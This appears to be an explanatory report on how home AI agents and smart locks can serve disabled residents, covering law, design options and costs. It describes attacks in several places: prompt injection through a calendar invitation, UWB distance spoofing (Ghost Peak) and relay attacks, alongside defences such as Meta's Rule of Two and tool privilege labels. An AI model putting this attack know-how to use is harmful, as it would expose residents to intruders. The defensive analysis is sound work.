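The committee that monitors the convention goes further than English law. In 2014 it said states should replace decisions made in a person's best interests with the best interpretation of their will and preferences. If someone clearly wants to go out at night and cannot grasp the danger, the Mental Capacity Act requires a carer to consider that wish but lets them override it. On the committee's view, the wish should guide the decision, which leaves the hard question of what to do when following it could kill the person.

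Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell warned in 2013 that there was little evidence on how well supported decision-making worked, and that a supporter could steer the person while appearing only to help. A relative who already has the Alexa password would find this especially easy. If the resident has two people to choose from, the supporter should therefore be the one who doesn't administer the account.

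### What families with autistic children can show

Parents face a version of this problem when they let a child go further alone. In *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five mothers in China whose autistic children were between 8 and 11, and analysed social media posts, including 47 that explicitly described life with autism. They found what they call "monitored independence", in which the child moves further from the parent, who still receives information and can step in.

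One boy insisted on going out by himself and shouted at his mother when he caught her following. A location watch let her follow from further away. Another mother went to the cinema after her daughter had fallen asleep. When she got an alert that the girl had left the bedroom, she spoke to her remotely, appeared on video and then drove home. The device let her respond before she got home, but the arrangement worked because she was free to return.

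The children also objected to being watched. One boy, who could not fully explain why, would turn his back on the camera, cover it or demand that his mother switch it off, which she sometimes did. The boy with the watch had to wear it outdoors but could usually take it off at home, and his family kept cameras out of the bedroom and bathroom. In every family, the parents kept the final say when they judged the danger serious.

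Parents have that final say because they have legal authority over a child of nine, but an adult's daughter does not gain such authority by worrying or paying for the broadband. Parents can also expect to loosen the monitoring as a child matures, whereas the family of someone with dementia will probably face pressure to tighten it, and needs to agree early on what the person would not accept. Xiang and colleagues heard only from mothers, so their study cannot show whether the children felt freer.

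These mothers' way of interpreting behaviour is more useful. A man with dementia who hangs a tea towel over the hall camera may be unable to say that he objects to it. In England, anyone deciding for him must still consider his wishes and feelings, and his covering the camera is evidence of both.

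## What accessibility law and security law require

Families can choose only from the settings a lock's maker offers. A lock sold in the European Union and the United States might open either through a smart speaker, after the resident says a code, or through a phone app. Accessibility law mostly doesn't cover such a lock, while a new European security law explicitly covers smart door locks. Neither requires or prohibits a spoken code.

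### Whether the European Accessibility Act applies

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), sets requirements for products that reach the market after June 28, 2025, but only the kinds listed in Article 2(1). These are general-purpose computers (including phones), self-service terminals, e-readers, and equipment for communications or audiovisual media.

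Locks are not on the list. German guidelines on the national version of the act, *Leitlinien für die Anwendung des Barrierefreiheitsstärkungsgesetzes*, treat the list as exhaustive. In their example, a company that makes fans has no duties under the act because fans aren't listed, and the same is true of a lock maker. The European Disability Forum has advised national organisations to press their governments to go further than the directive, for example by adding smart household appliances.

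Smart speakers are a harder case. They are unlikely to count as general-purpose computers, because recital 25 excludes specialised computers inside consumer electronics. But Article 2(1)(c) applies to interactive equipment "used for electronic communications services". The law firm Bird & Bird's *Understanding the impact of the European Accessibility Act on Medical Devices* describes the definition of those services as broad, including traditional and modern forms of communication, so a speaker that makes calls seems to fit. However, recital 30 refers to equipment people will foreseeably use *primarily* for communication, and calls are a small part of what a speaker does. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it, so a court could decide either way.

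The act also applies to communications services, and Annex I requires their providers to make the products used in the service accessible. Because Amazon offers a calling service on the Echo, it might have to make the device accessible for calls, but not necessarily for opening a door.

Irish regulators' guidance doesn't settle the question. *Products and services covered by the European Accessibility Act*, from the CCPC, which enforces the act for products, mentions neither locks nor speakers but says the act extends to future products that fit its definitions. *Accessibility of audiovisual media services*, from the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, mentions smart speakers alongside smart TVs as products that provide access to audiovisual services. Under Article 3(7), such equipment counts only if its main purpose is to provide that access, a test that a speaker with a screen could meet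 more easily than one without.

The lock's app counts as e-commerce under the act only if consumers use it to make a contract. Bitkom's *Anforderungen aus dem Barrierefreiheitsstärkungsgesetz (BFSG)* (2025), a guide from the German digital industry association, says that the act covers the whole of any site or app where consumers book and pay, including chatbots. On that reading, a lock maker that sells a subscription in its app might also have to make the unlock button accessible.

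| Part of the system | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| The lock | No |
| A speaker without a screen | Probably not, though its calling function makes this arguable |
| A speaker with a screen for video | Unsettled |
| The phone and its operating system | Yes |
| An app that only controls the lock | Probably not |
| An app that also sells a subscription | Yes for the sale, perhaps for the whole app |
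| The website that sells the lock | Yes |

A shop must therefore let a blind customer buy the lock without help, but nobody has to ensure that the customer can open it.

### What the act would require of a smart speaker

If the act did apply to speakers, point 2 of Annex I, Section I would address several problems that residents have with codes and voice checks. Makers would have to provide:

- alternatives to speech, under (b)
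- alternatives to fine motor control, under (h)
- privacy for people who use accessibility features, under (k)
- an alternative to biometric identification, under (l)
- enough time to respond, under (m)

The rule on biometrics would protect people who speak through a communication aid from being locked out by a door that opens only for a recognised human voice. The rule on time would help people whom the assistant cuts off before they finish saying a code. If voice control counts as an accessibility feature, making someone say a code in front of a visitor is hard to reconcile with the rule on privacy.

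These alternatives need not all suit the same person. CCPC explains that the act's general performance criteria call for at least one way to use a product without speaking, one for people with limited strength or hand control, and one for people with limited cognition. A maker could offer the phone app to people who cannot speak and the spoken code to people who cannot use their hands. A man with cerebral palsy who has unclear speech and little hand control might be unable to use either, even though the maker apparently met both criteria.

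Annex I also prohibits self-service terminals from requiring a user to activate an accessibility feature before they can turn on the feature they need. This rule would help with Alexa's voice unlocking, which stays off until someone enables it in an app, if it applied to devices in the home. It covers only terminals such as cash machines and ticket machines.

Makers can claim an exemption if compliance would fundamentally alter the product or impose a disproportionate burden. Under the German guidelines, the company makes this assessment itself, must normally keep a record of it for five years, and must inform the authority, which can check it. A lock maker could reasonably argue that a lock that opens for anyone is a fundamentally different product. That would justify requiring some proof of identity, but not accepting a code as the only proof.

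### American law on makers and public services

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) places duties on service providers, not product designers. Title III (42 U.S.C. § 12182) prohibits discrimination in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Its regulations do not require shops to stock accessible goods (28 CFR § 36.307). A resident could argue that Google's agent is a service open to the public, but courts disagree about whether the ADA applies to businesses that exist only online.

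One federal law, 47 U.S.C. § 617, requires manufacturers to make equipment for internet calls and messages accessible if they can do so with reasonable effort and expense. The Federal Communications Commission can waive this requirement for multipurpose products that are mainly for something else. As in Europe, the law is therefore more likely to protect a speaker's calling function than its control of the door.

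Public bodies have wider duties. If a city housing agency gave residents voice-controlled locks, Title II of the ADA would require it to make reasonable modifications for a resident who could not say the code, unless the changes would fundamentally alter the service (28 CFR § 35.130(b)(7)). Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act places similar duties on organisations that receive federal money. The agency could meet its duty with a keypad, a key fob or a different lock, so the maker would still not have to change anything.

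### When a landlord must allow an accessible lock

The Fair Housing Act gives disabled American tenants a more direct right to modify their homes. Under 42 U.S.C. § 3604(f)(3)(A), a landlord may not refuse a reasonable modification that a disabled tenant needs for full enjoyment of the home. The tenant pays for it, and the landlord can require them to restore the interior when they leave, where that is reasonable. In federally funded housing, the landlord usually has to pay for structural changes unless the cost would be an undue burden.

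A tenant who cannot turn a key has a strong case for a motorised lock on their own front door. The case is especially strong if the lock replaces only the inside half of the deadbolt, because the landlord's key still works. A landlord could reasonably insist on keeping a way in for emergencies. The case is harder to make for the shared entrance, because a weaker check there puts every household in the building at risk.

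Some landlords replace keys with an app. A tenant who cannot use the app because of a disability can ask for a key or fob under the Fair Housing Act (42 U.S.C. § 3604(f)(3)(B)), which requires landlords to make reasonable exceptions to their rules and practices. The act exempts some small landlords, including many who live in a building with no more than four homes.

In Europe, each country sets its own tenancy law. Section 554 of the German Civil Code lets tenants demand permission for alterations that serve disabled people or protect against burglary, unless the landlord cannot reasonably be expected to agree. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 does not require landlords to alter a home's physical features, but under Schedule 4, adapting a door entry system does not count as such an alteration. A landlord may therefore have to adapt one as a reasonable adjustment, and cannot pass the cost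 to the tenant.

A resident's best legal argument is therefore often against a landlord or a public body. The tests in these laws depend on what is reasonable for one person in one building, so a court can weigh that person's needs against the neighbours' security, whereas product law sets one standard for every customer.

### WCAG 2.2 and codes that people must remember

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are an international standard for websites, and many laws refer to them. Version 2.2 added a criterion on logging in. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* describes a "cognitive function test" as one that requires people to remember, manipulate or transcribe information. Under the criterion, a login step may depend on such a test only if the site offers another method that avoids one, or a mechanism that helps, such as letting a password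 manager fill in the field. The criterion also permits tests in which people recognise objects or pictures they supplied themselves.

A spoken code is a cognitive function test because the resident has to remember it. A password manager cannot say the code for them. The closest equivalent is a communication aid that speaks a stored code at the press of a button, but few residents with dementia will own one.

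Google's hand-off would probably still meet the criterion, because a phone that checks a face or fingerprint does not test memory, and the app would therefore count as an alternative method. Other WCAG criteria address people who cannot use a touchscreen, but a product could meet each criterion separately and still offer no method that works for someone who can neither remember a code nor touch a screen.

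W3C applies the same reasoning to account recovery, which must also include a method that does not test memory. A maker that followed this principle would respond to three forgotten codes by offering a reset that did not depend on remembering something else.

The criterion has little legal force over a door lock or a speaker because it concerns logging in to existing accounts on websites. Some authorities extend it to apps, as Hong Kong's government does in the Digital Policy Office's *9.23 WCAG 2.2 Success Criterion 3.3.8*. Bitkom names WCAG 2.2 and the European standard EN 301 549 as the main technical references for the German accessibility act. ETSI published a draft revision of EN 301 549, *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services*, in November 2025. In the United States, the Justice Department's 2024 rule for state and local government websites and apps adopted WCAG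 2.1, which does not contain the criterion.

### Security rules for locks and home assistants

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) sets security rules for nearly all connected products. Annex III lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" and "smart door locks" among the important products. According to a summary by the European Parliament, smart locks and similar products face a stricter assessment because of the harm they could do to users' health, security or safety.

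Both products are in class I, the less strictly regulated of the two classes of important product. *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101* explains that makers of class I products need an outside assessment only if they neither meet harmonised standards nor hold a suitable European cybersecurity certificate.

The duties start on two dates. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required makers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This includes products already on the market. The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Makers will have to:

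- assess the security risks of the product (Article 13(2))
- ship it with secure default settings (Annex I, Part I)
- prevent unauthorised access through "appropriate control mechanisms" (Annex I, Part I)
- fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time (Article 13(8))

Breaking the main requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 64).

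None of this requires a maker to use a spoken code. A maker could choose a key fob, a voice check or a bedside switch if its risk assessment supported it. The rule on defaults applies to the product as delivered and does not prevent a resident from choosing a different method later. The Cyber Resilience Act is therefore not a fair reason to offer disabled customers no alternative.

Amazon's three-try limit may even conflict with the act. Annex I requires makers to protect a product's essential functions from denial-of-service attacks, in which someone stops a system from working for its rightful users. A stranger who says three wrong codes through a window stops the lock from working for a resident who can open the door only by voice. No court has considered this argument, and Amazon could reply that the door still opens with a key or an app.

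A European Parliament report on the bill proposed that makers distinguish security updates from functionality updates where feasible, and the final act requires them to provide the two separately where technically possible. A resident could then install a security fix without accepting a new agent that lacks a function the old one had. This would not help if the maker changed the agent on its own servers, as Google can.

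Britain's narrower rules took effect on April 29, 2024. Regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 require makers of connected consumer products to avoid shared default passwords, publish a way to report security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. The regulations allow PINs that the resident chooses and locks that use no PIN.

The United States has no comparable federal law for consumer devices. California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features suited to their function (Civil Code § 1798.91.04), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead customers about security.

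### The AI Act's rules on disability and vulnerability

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act seem as if they might help a resident when the agent refuses a request. Article 16(l) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to meet the EU's accessibility requirements. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

An ordinary home agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, does not include opening doors at home, and it excludes biometric checks used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. An agent could also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain other EU laws. That might have applied to AI in a motorised door, which EU law treats as machinery, but amendments in 2026 exempted machinery from direct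 application of the AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for such AI under the machinery rules, and these may not include accessibility.

The same amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A disabled resident could not rely on Article 16(l) before the relevant date, even if it applied to their agent.

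The ban on exploiting vulnerability already applies, and the amendments did not weaken it. It covers AI that materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that refuses to open a door may cause harm, but it does not exploit the resident's disability to change what they do. The ban would be more likely to apply to an agent that repeatedly sold subscriptions to a woman with dementia because she tended to say yes, if her losses were serious enough.

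One accessibility duty in the AI Act already applies to home agents. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, in a way that meets any applicable accessibility requirements. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the 2026 delay does not cover systems that interact directly with people. The Act therefore protects a resident's access to this notice, but not to the lock that Gemini controls.

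### Where the rules conflict

For most residents who are excluded by a code, no accessibility rule applies to the lock and no security rule requires the code. The EU's rules for radio equipment create a more direct conflict between accessibility and security. Since August 1, 2025, they have included security requirements for internet-connected products. Makers can usually show that they comply by following the standard EN 18031, but in 2025 the Commission decided that they cannot rely on it if their product lets users go without a password.

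That restriction makes sense for a camera that anyone on the internet might reach, but it discourages makers from offering a simple way to turn off passwords for a resident who cannot remember them. A maker can still offer one, but must then have an outside body assess the product, which takes time and money. It is unclear whether a spoken code for a single action counts as a password under this rule.

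Neither the Accessibility Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act sets a general rule for which takes priority when accessibility and security conflict. A maker can often satisfy both laws by offering a second secure method, such as a fob or a switch with its own digital key. The laws permit this but do not require it for a lock.

### Enforcement and court cases

There appears to be no published court decision or regulatory action in the EU, Britain or the United States about a home agent that refused to open a door for a disabled person. Early litigation under European accessibility rules has concerned online shopping. In November 2025, French disability associations took four grocery chains to court over websites and apps that blind customers could not use.

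In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Tapplock, a Canadian company that had advertised its internet-connected padlocks as secure. According to the FTC, researchers had found ways to open them, including by unscrewing the back. The settlement required Tapplock to set up a security programme and have it regularly assessed by an outside party. The case concerned false assurances, so it doesn't establish how strict a lock's checks on its owner must be.

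The closest case about access involved a Manhattan apartment building where the landlord had installed an app-operated smart lock at the entrance. Five tenants sued, saying that one tenant's 93-year-old husband had become virtually housebound because he could not use it. In a 2019 settlement, the landlord agreed to give the tenants physical keys. The settlement set no precedent. Its remedy also would not have helped a tenant who could not turn a key.

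## Ways to fit the limits to the user, and the attacks each allows

Lock makers may offer a second secure way to open a door, even where no law requires one. Six designs could replace the spoken code or narrow the times when an agent can use the lock, but each still allows some attack. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) lists attackers including outsiders, malicious insiders, and people who feed a system false sounds or images. Dependent residents have unusually many potential insiders because carers handle their phones, wheelchairs and communication aids every day.

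### A key fob, phone or tag instead of a code

Google's exception for a nearby key fob uses NFC, the short-range radio in contactless bank cards. But Google also requires the code for unlocking and does not explain how the two rules fit together, so a maker would have to ask Google before relying on the exception.

NFC works over only a few centimetres, so a resident who cannot lift a fob would need a longer-range tag on the wheelchair. But if the wheelchair stood in the hall overnight, the tag would keep the code requirement switched off, and anyone could open the door by shouting through the letterbox. To prevent this, the lock has to detect which side of the door the tag is on.

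Ultra-wideband (UWB) locks can do this. The lock and the phone exchange very short radio pulses, and the time they take gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − phone's reply time) / 2

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a phone 12 metres away adds 80 nanoseconds to the round trip. A thief who relays the signal between a distant phone and the lock adds more delay, which makes the phone seem even further away.

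The Aqara U400 was the first lock on sale with this technology, according to Consumer Reports' *The Aqara Smart Lock U400 Detects When You Get Home* (2026). It cost $269.99 in January and opened when an authorised iPhone or Apple Watch came within a few feet. The reviewer used it for two weeks without touching the lock or his phone. It needs a smart-home hub but works without the internet. HomeKit News' *Aqara launches Smart Lock U400 with UWB Hands-Free Unlocking* (2026) reports that the lock also measures the direction of approach, so it does not open for someone indoors or walking past.

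Other phones can now use the same method. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Introducing Aliro 1.0* (2026) announced the finished Aliro standard in February, with support from Apple, Google and Samsung. The alliance certified the U400 in March. Buyers still have to check whether their phone model will work. Schlage excludes several cheaper iPhones, including the 16e and 17e, from hands-free unlocking on its own lock.

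Colin Hughes, a disabled campaigner who opens his own door by voice, welcomes the U400 in Aestumanda's *A new smart lock hints at what accessibility-first smart homes could become*. He points out that voice control fails people whose speech is weak or varies from day to day, and that many of them cannot use a touchscreen either. A hands-free lock unlocks without their having to do anything at the door. But, like Google's home key, it cannot let a visitor in for someone in bed, and it stops working when the phone's battery runs out. Charging devices was one of the tasks that the wheelchair users in Ding and colleagues' study wanted help with. The lock also only draws back the bolt, so someone who cannot push the door needs an automatic opener. In the same study, that added roughly $2,300 for each of the eight people who wanted to open and close doors.

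The simplest attack is to take the phone. With Apple's Express Mode, the key works while the phone is locked, according to Allegion's *Do I Have to Use FaceID with Home Keys?* Owners can turn the mode on for a watch and leave it off for a phone. Hands-free unlocking works only if the owner has unlocked the device within the past 24 hours, according to Homebuilding & Renovating's *Apple Home launches hands free smart lock*. That limits how long a thief can use a stolen phone, but a carer who borrows one for ten minutes will be well within the limit.

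An attacker can also falsify the distance. In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021) made Apple's UWB chips report 0 metres when the true distance was 12 metres. The attack used $65 of equipment and succeeded in up to 4% of attempts, whereas designers of gates usually aim for a success rate of about one in a million. If a lock required three matching measurements, and the errors were independent, the attacker's chance would fall from 4% to about one in 15,600. Leu and colleagues note that people expect a door to respond in under a second, which leaves little time for extra checks. A resident who would otherwise wait half an hour for a carer can spare two more seconds, so a maker could offer a slower, stricter setting.

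The researchers tested chips in phones and development kits, not door locks, and makers may have improved the chips since 2021. Aqara says the U400 resists relay attacks, but one of the protections it names, a scrambled timing sequence, was also part of the system that Leu and colleagues defeated. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) reports that a relay, combined with interference with the distance measurement, opened a car's doors because the car kept using an old reading.

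### Confirming with a switch, the eyes or a communication aid

A resident who cannot say a code may be able to answer the agent on a screen. *Optimizing Communication in Ataxia*, a review of aids for people with poor coordination, describes users who look at an on-screen key and select it by holding their gaze, blinking or pressing a switch. The agent could show "Unlock the front door?" on the same screen, and the resident could select an answer the same way.

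People learn such controls quickly if the control suits them. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024), 24 wheelchair users at a German trade fair were asked to fetch objects with a robot arm. Sixteen steered with head movements and eight with a joystick, and 16 of the 24 also tried large buttons that work with any part of the body. All 24 managed the task after a practice run with individual help. The researchers chose each person's device to suit their abilities, whereas a maker that offers only a single confirmation button gives every user the same control.

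Apple Pay is a useful precedent for fitting a confirmation step to the user. To approve a payment, an iPhone or iPad user normally double-clicks a button on the side. Tobii Dynavox's *How do I use Apple Pay® on a TD Pilot?* (2021) shows people who control a tablet with their eyes how to confirm from an on-screen menu instead. Like any confirmation, this proves that someone meant to pay, but not who they are. In *iOS 15*, a thread on Apple's support forum, itoldusoandso asked whether the menu also replaced the Face ID check, and another user answered that the phone requires both.

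A lock would need the same separation between identification and intent. The communication aid or switch could hold a digital key that identifies it to the lock, while the resident's selection shows intent. Anyone who picks up the device would also have the key, so a carer could use it to open the door. If the aid is controlled by eye gaze, the resident could also select "yes" by accident while reading the screen. Requiring two selections in different corners of the screen would make such accidents rarer but would tire some users.

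Another forum user complained in *Apple Pay with a broken side button* that turning on Apple's alternative itself requires a double-click, a flaw that a lock maker should avoid. Tobii Dynavox warns that some of its customers may need a helper for these steps. Dedicated environmental control units already open doors by switch or gaze, but no mainstream home agent appears to accept either in place of a lock's spoken code. People also usually can't use eye control at night, because the screen is out of position.

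### Getting out without a code

Google requires a code to unlock a door, even when a resident is trying to escape a fire. A maker could drop the code for requests from inside the home and keep it for requests from outside, which could come from a burglar.

Unlocking the door to let someone out also lets in anyone standing outside, so it should unlock only if there is evidence that the request came from indoors. A wired button beside the bed or at wheelchair height in the hall can provide that evidence, as long as nobody can reach it through the letterbox. A voice request picked up by a microphone is not enough, because the neighbour in Missouri opened a door by shouting from outside.

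An intruder who has climbed through a window could use the exit button to leave with stolen goods, and a visitor could use it to let in a friend. The added risk is small because both could do the same at most front doors by turning the knob. The button lets residents with weak hands open the door themselves. It is less suitable for people with dementia who are likely to walk into danger, although an alarm can alert a relative when the door opens.

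UWB locks already detect whether a phone is inside or outside, but they keep the door locked when the phone is inside so that the door doesn't open whenever someone walks through the hall. A resident who wants to leave through that door needs a separate control. Door openers with an indoor push button have been sold for many years, but there does not seem to be a home agent that waives the code only for people inside.

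A maker might also let the agent unlock the door when a smoke alarm goes off. If the agent recognised the alarm by its sound, a burglar could play a recording outside the window. The alarm would need to send the lock a signal that an outsider cannot copy.

### Limits by time, visitor and number of uses

Google and Apple already let households give a carer access on a schedule, and iMore's *Apple Home will soon unlock your front door for you automatically* reported Apple's plan for time-limited guests in 2024. A carer with a keypad code can come in without the resident having to say a code aloud, which others could overhear. Scheduled access is probably the easiest improvement for someone in bed whose visitors mostly come at known times.

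If a carer visits every morning and evening, and the household allows an hour for each arrival, the code works for 14 of the 168 hours in a week. Someone who found the code and tried it at a random time would fail about 92% of the time. The carer could still get in during those hours, and so could anyone with the code who learned the schedule from the carer. A carer who arrived two hours late would be locked out, so the resident needs another way to let them in.

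If a code works only once, a visitor who overhears it cannot reuse it. Some keypad locks accept such codes. For voice unlocking, a communication aid could store a list of codes and speak the next one each time, but a resident with memory loss could not keep track of such a list. A daily cap of, say, six unlocking requests is riskier, because a child could use them all and leave the resident unable to open the door by voice.

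The lock or its maker's server should store the schedule of visits. If the agent took visiting times from the resident's calendar, anyone who could send the resident an invitation could add a fake visit.

These features also need testing before a household relies on them. The Consumer Reports reviewer could not create separate keypad codes for other people in Apple's app until he deleted his old lock from it. He had the same problem in Google's app, and deleting the old lock did not fix it. The alliance behind the Aliro standard has left secure sharing of digital keys to a later version.

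### Approval from someone elsewhere

With remote approval, the agent sends the resident's request to a person the resident has chosen. A daughter, for example, might get a message with a picture from the doorbell camera and tap to open the door. None of the large makers appears to sell this as a single feature. The closest is remote control, which Schlage offers through Apple's Home app if the household has a hub, but the resident has to contact the daughter before she can open the door.

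Checking with a relative would help residents whose speech the agent cannot understand well enough for a code, and those who find it hard to judge whether a caller is genuine, but it works only when someone answers. If one relative responds in time 70% of the time, the resident's request fails 30% of the time. Adding a second, equally reliable relative cuts that to 9% if their absences are independent. Both are probably asleep at three in the morning, so the failure rate at night would be much higher.

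Every remote approver is another person an attacker can deceive. An impostor in a carer's uniform may look genuine in a small picture, and somebody who approves four requests a day will soon stop looking closely. A thief who steals an approver's phone may be able to open the door from anywhere. An abusive relative who becomes the only approver can veto visitors and outings. Remote approval is therefore safer as an additional way to open the door than as a permission the resident always needs. If nobody answers a request, the agent should turn to another method instead of refusing.

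### No unlocking while the agent handles outside content

The attack through a calendar invitation needed an agent that could read strangers' text and operate a window in the same conversation. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* sets out a general way to prevent this. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these abilities within one session:

- processing material that may be untrustworthy
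- reaching sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

Unlocking a door uses the second and third, so an agent that can unlock one must not read outside material in that session. Software outside the model could enforce this by removing the lock from the agent's tools as soon as the agent opens an email, a calendar or a web page. When the resident next asks to unlock the door, the software would start a new session containing only that request.

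*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) shows what such software would need. Its framework attaches fixed labels to an agent's tools. A timed switch is labeled "physical", "high" and "trusted", and a Wikipedia search is labeled "external", "low" and "unfiltered". A rule based on these labels can stop the agent from using the switch once unfiltered material has entered the conversation.

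The framework also labels speech recognition as external and unfiltered. That makes sense in a home, where the microphone also picks up the television and passers-by. Taken strictly, Meta's rule would then forbid unlocking by voice unless the resident also confirmed the command in a way that a loudspeaker or a stranger could not, such as by pressing a switch.

The resident would notice no difference for most requests, but the rule would block those that depend on the calendar. The rule would fail if planted text could make the agent save an automation or note that a later session followed, so the software would have to apply the same labels to anything the agent stores. The rule would not protect against overheard codes or stolen phones.

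No major home agent advertises a temporary bar of this kind, but Home Assistant has a permanent one. Its built-in interface for language models reaches only devices the owner has chosen to expose, according to *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*. The researchers found this too limiting for their experiments and connected their agent through a broader interface, which shows how easily people can give up a safe default to get a more capable agent.

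### Comparing the costs for two residents

Applying the earlier formula to a whole year makes the designs easier to compare. The formula adds the expected loss from letting intruders in to the expected loss from refusing the resident.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each resident makes 1,000 genuine requests a year, one person a year tries to get in through the agent, and a successful entry costs $10,000. A refusal costs 10 cents for a resident who can use a key, and $20 for one who cannot and has to wait for help.

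| Limit | False acceptance | False rejection | Yearly cost with a usable key | Yearly cost without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-out | 0% | 100% | $100 | $20,000 |
| Spoken code | 1% | 20% | $120 | $4,100 |
| Nearby tag instead of a code | 5% | 2% | $502 | $900 |

The carve-out is the best option for the resident with a key. For the other resident, it is by far the worst, and the tag is the best even though it lets in five times as many attackers as the code.

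The spoken code becomes cheaper than the carve-out once a refusal costs more than 12.5 cents, and the tag becomes cheaper than the code once a refusal costs more than $2.22. For someone who cannot use a key, most of the plausible range for the cost of a refusal is above $2.22. At $20 a refusal, the tag keeps its advantage unless the household faces more than nine attempts a year or loses more than $90,000 from each entry.

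Real rates vary much more between people than the table suggests. *Design Recommendations Based on Speech Analysis for Disability-Friendly Interfaces* (2023) tested Alexa with seven disabled people. Alexa misrecognised 46.8% of what one participant with impaired speech said, and 100% of what another said. If a spoken code were required, the second person would have every request refused, just as under a carve-out, but anyone else who had learned the code could still get in.

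The code's false acceptance rate depends on who tries it. A stranger who guesses will nearly always fail, but a former carer who knows the code will always succeed. If one in five unauthorised attempts came from someone who knew the code, the rate would be at least 20%, and the tag would be a better choice for both residents. The tag would be better only if the former carer could not get hold of it too.

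Adding a different kind of evidence can reduce both errors at once. In *PromptShield Home*, the simple detectors and the video model were never both right about the same clip. A program that always chose whichever was right would have handled 16 of the 17 clips correctly, compared with 13 for the video model alone. Nobody has built that program, but the result suggests why requiring a nearby tag along with a voice request may work better than a stricter voice test.

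### What the formula leaves out

Rare deaths can change which option has the lower average cost. Suppose one intrusion in 50 ends in a death, counted as a $5 million loss. The average loss from entry rises to $110,000, and the spoken code becomes cheaper than the tag for the resident without a key. Now suppose one refusal in a million also ends in a death, because the resident cannot escape a fire. That adds $5 to the average cost of a refusal and makes the tag cheaper again. Nobody has measured either probability for home agents, so the formula cannot show which option is better when deaths account for most of the expected cost.

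The number of attacks also depends on the design. If thieves learned that a cheap device opened a popular lock, they would attack that lock more often, and the maker's estimate of attacks from the previous year would be far too low. An attack through planted text can reach thousands of homes at once, while a thief has to steal phones one at a time. A maker therefore has good reason to be much stricter about remote attacks than about attacks that require someone at the door.

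Refusals are also spread unevenly. A resident whose voice fades during illness may have requests accepted for months and then refused all week, when carers visit most often. The formula adds together losses that fall on different people, and a maker that counted only its own would choose the carve-out for everyone.

### Choosing for three residents

The first example is a man who speaks clearly but cannot use his hands. A UWB lock and an automatic opener would let him go out and come home with his phone mounted on his wheelchair. Three of the 17 people in Ding and colleagues' study used their phones only by voice, so he might be able to do the same. Regular carers could have scheduled keypad codes, so he would need the spoken code only for unexpected visitors and fewer people would overhear it. His main risks are a dead battery and someone taking the phone from its mount. Blocking the agent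 from unlocking the door after it has read outside content would be only a small inconvenience to him, provided that a fresh request worked straight away.

A voice check would not suit a woman who speaks through a communication aid, so the aid should send the request with its own digital key and ask her to confirm it on the screen. Until a maker offers that, she could have the aid speak the code. At night, when the aid is on its stand across the room, a single switch wired to the door opener would be more dependable than eye control. Two of the six people in Sime and colleagues' trial never used their eye-controlled system, so she should try the new controls at home before anyone removes her old ones. Carers who position the aid can also operate it. A lock that recorded each opening and which device requested it would at least let her, or someone she trusts, check for openings she did not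 request.

The third resident has early dementia, but she speaks well and has no difficulty with her hands. She loses keys and forgets codes. With a fingerprint reader, which the U400 has, she only has to remember to touch the lock. A hands-free phone key would suit her less, because it stops working if she leaves the phone in a drawer or has not unlocked it for a day. She should be able to leave without a code, with an alert to her daughter if she goes out at night. Remote approval could help when a stranger asks to come in, but requiring it for her to go out would restrict her far more.

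There is little evidence for the third case. Ding and colleagues excluded people with more than mild cognitive impairment. They cite a study of five people with Alzheimer's disease and their care partners, in which every pair made progress towards its goals but the technology was sometimes more trouble than it was worth. Her needs will also change, so whoever sets up the lock should arrange a date to review it.

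### Who decides that a resident needs a looser limit

To find out what a resident can do, a maker could accept the resident's word, ask for a medical certificate, or rely on someone who has watched the resident use the equipment. A diagnosis is a poor guide to what someone can do. The occupational therapist in Ding and colleagues' study watched each person do five tasks on a phone, such as making a call and sending a text. The therapist also assessed speech, sight, hearing and movement, and let people try several controls before choosing one. After such an assessment, a therapist can tell the maker that a resident cannot say a code or touch a screen, and the maker does not need to know why.

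Professional assessment takes time, and many residents have no therapist. It would be unfair to require an assessment for an alternative that is as secure as the code, such as a fob or a switch with its own digital key. Those should be ordinary settings open to every customer. An assessment makes more sense when a resident wants to remove a check without replacing it, because that makes the home easier for anyone to enter.

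A certificate that a resident needs another method does not show that the person holding the phone or calling customer support is the resident.

### How people could abuse an accessibility setting

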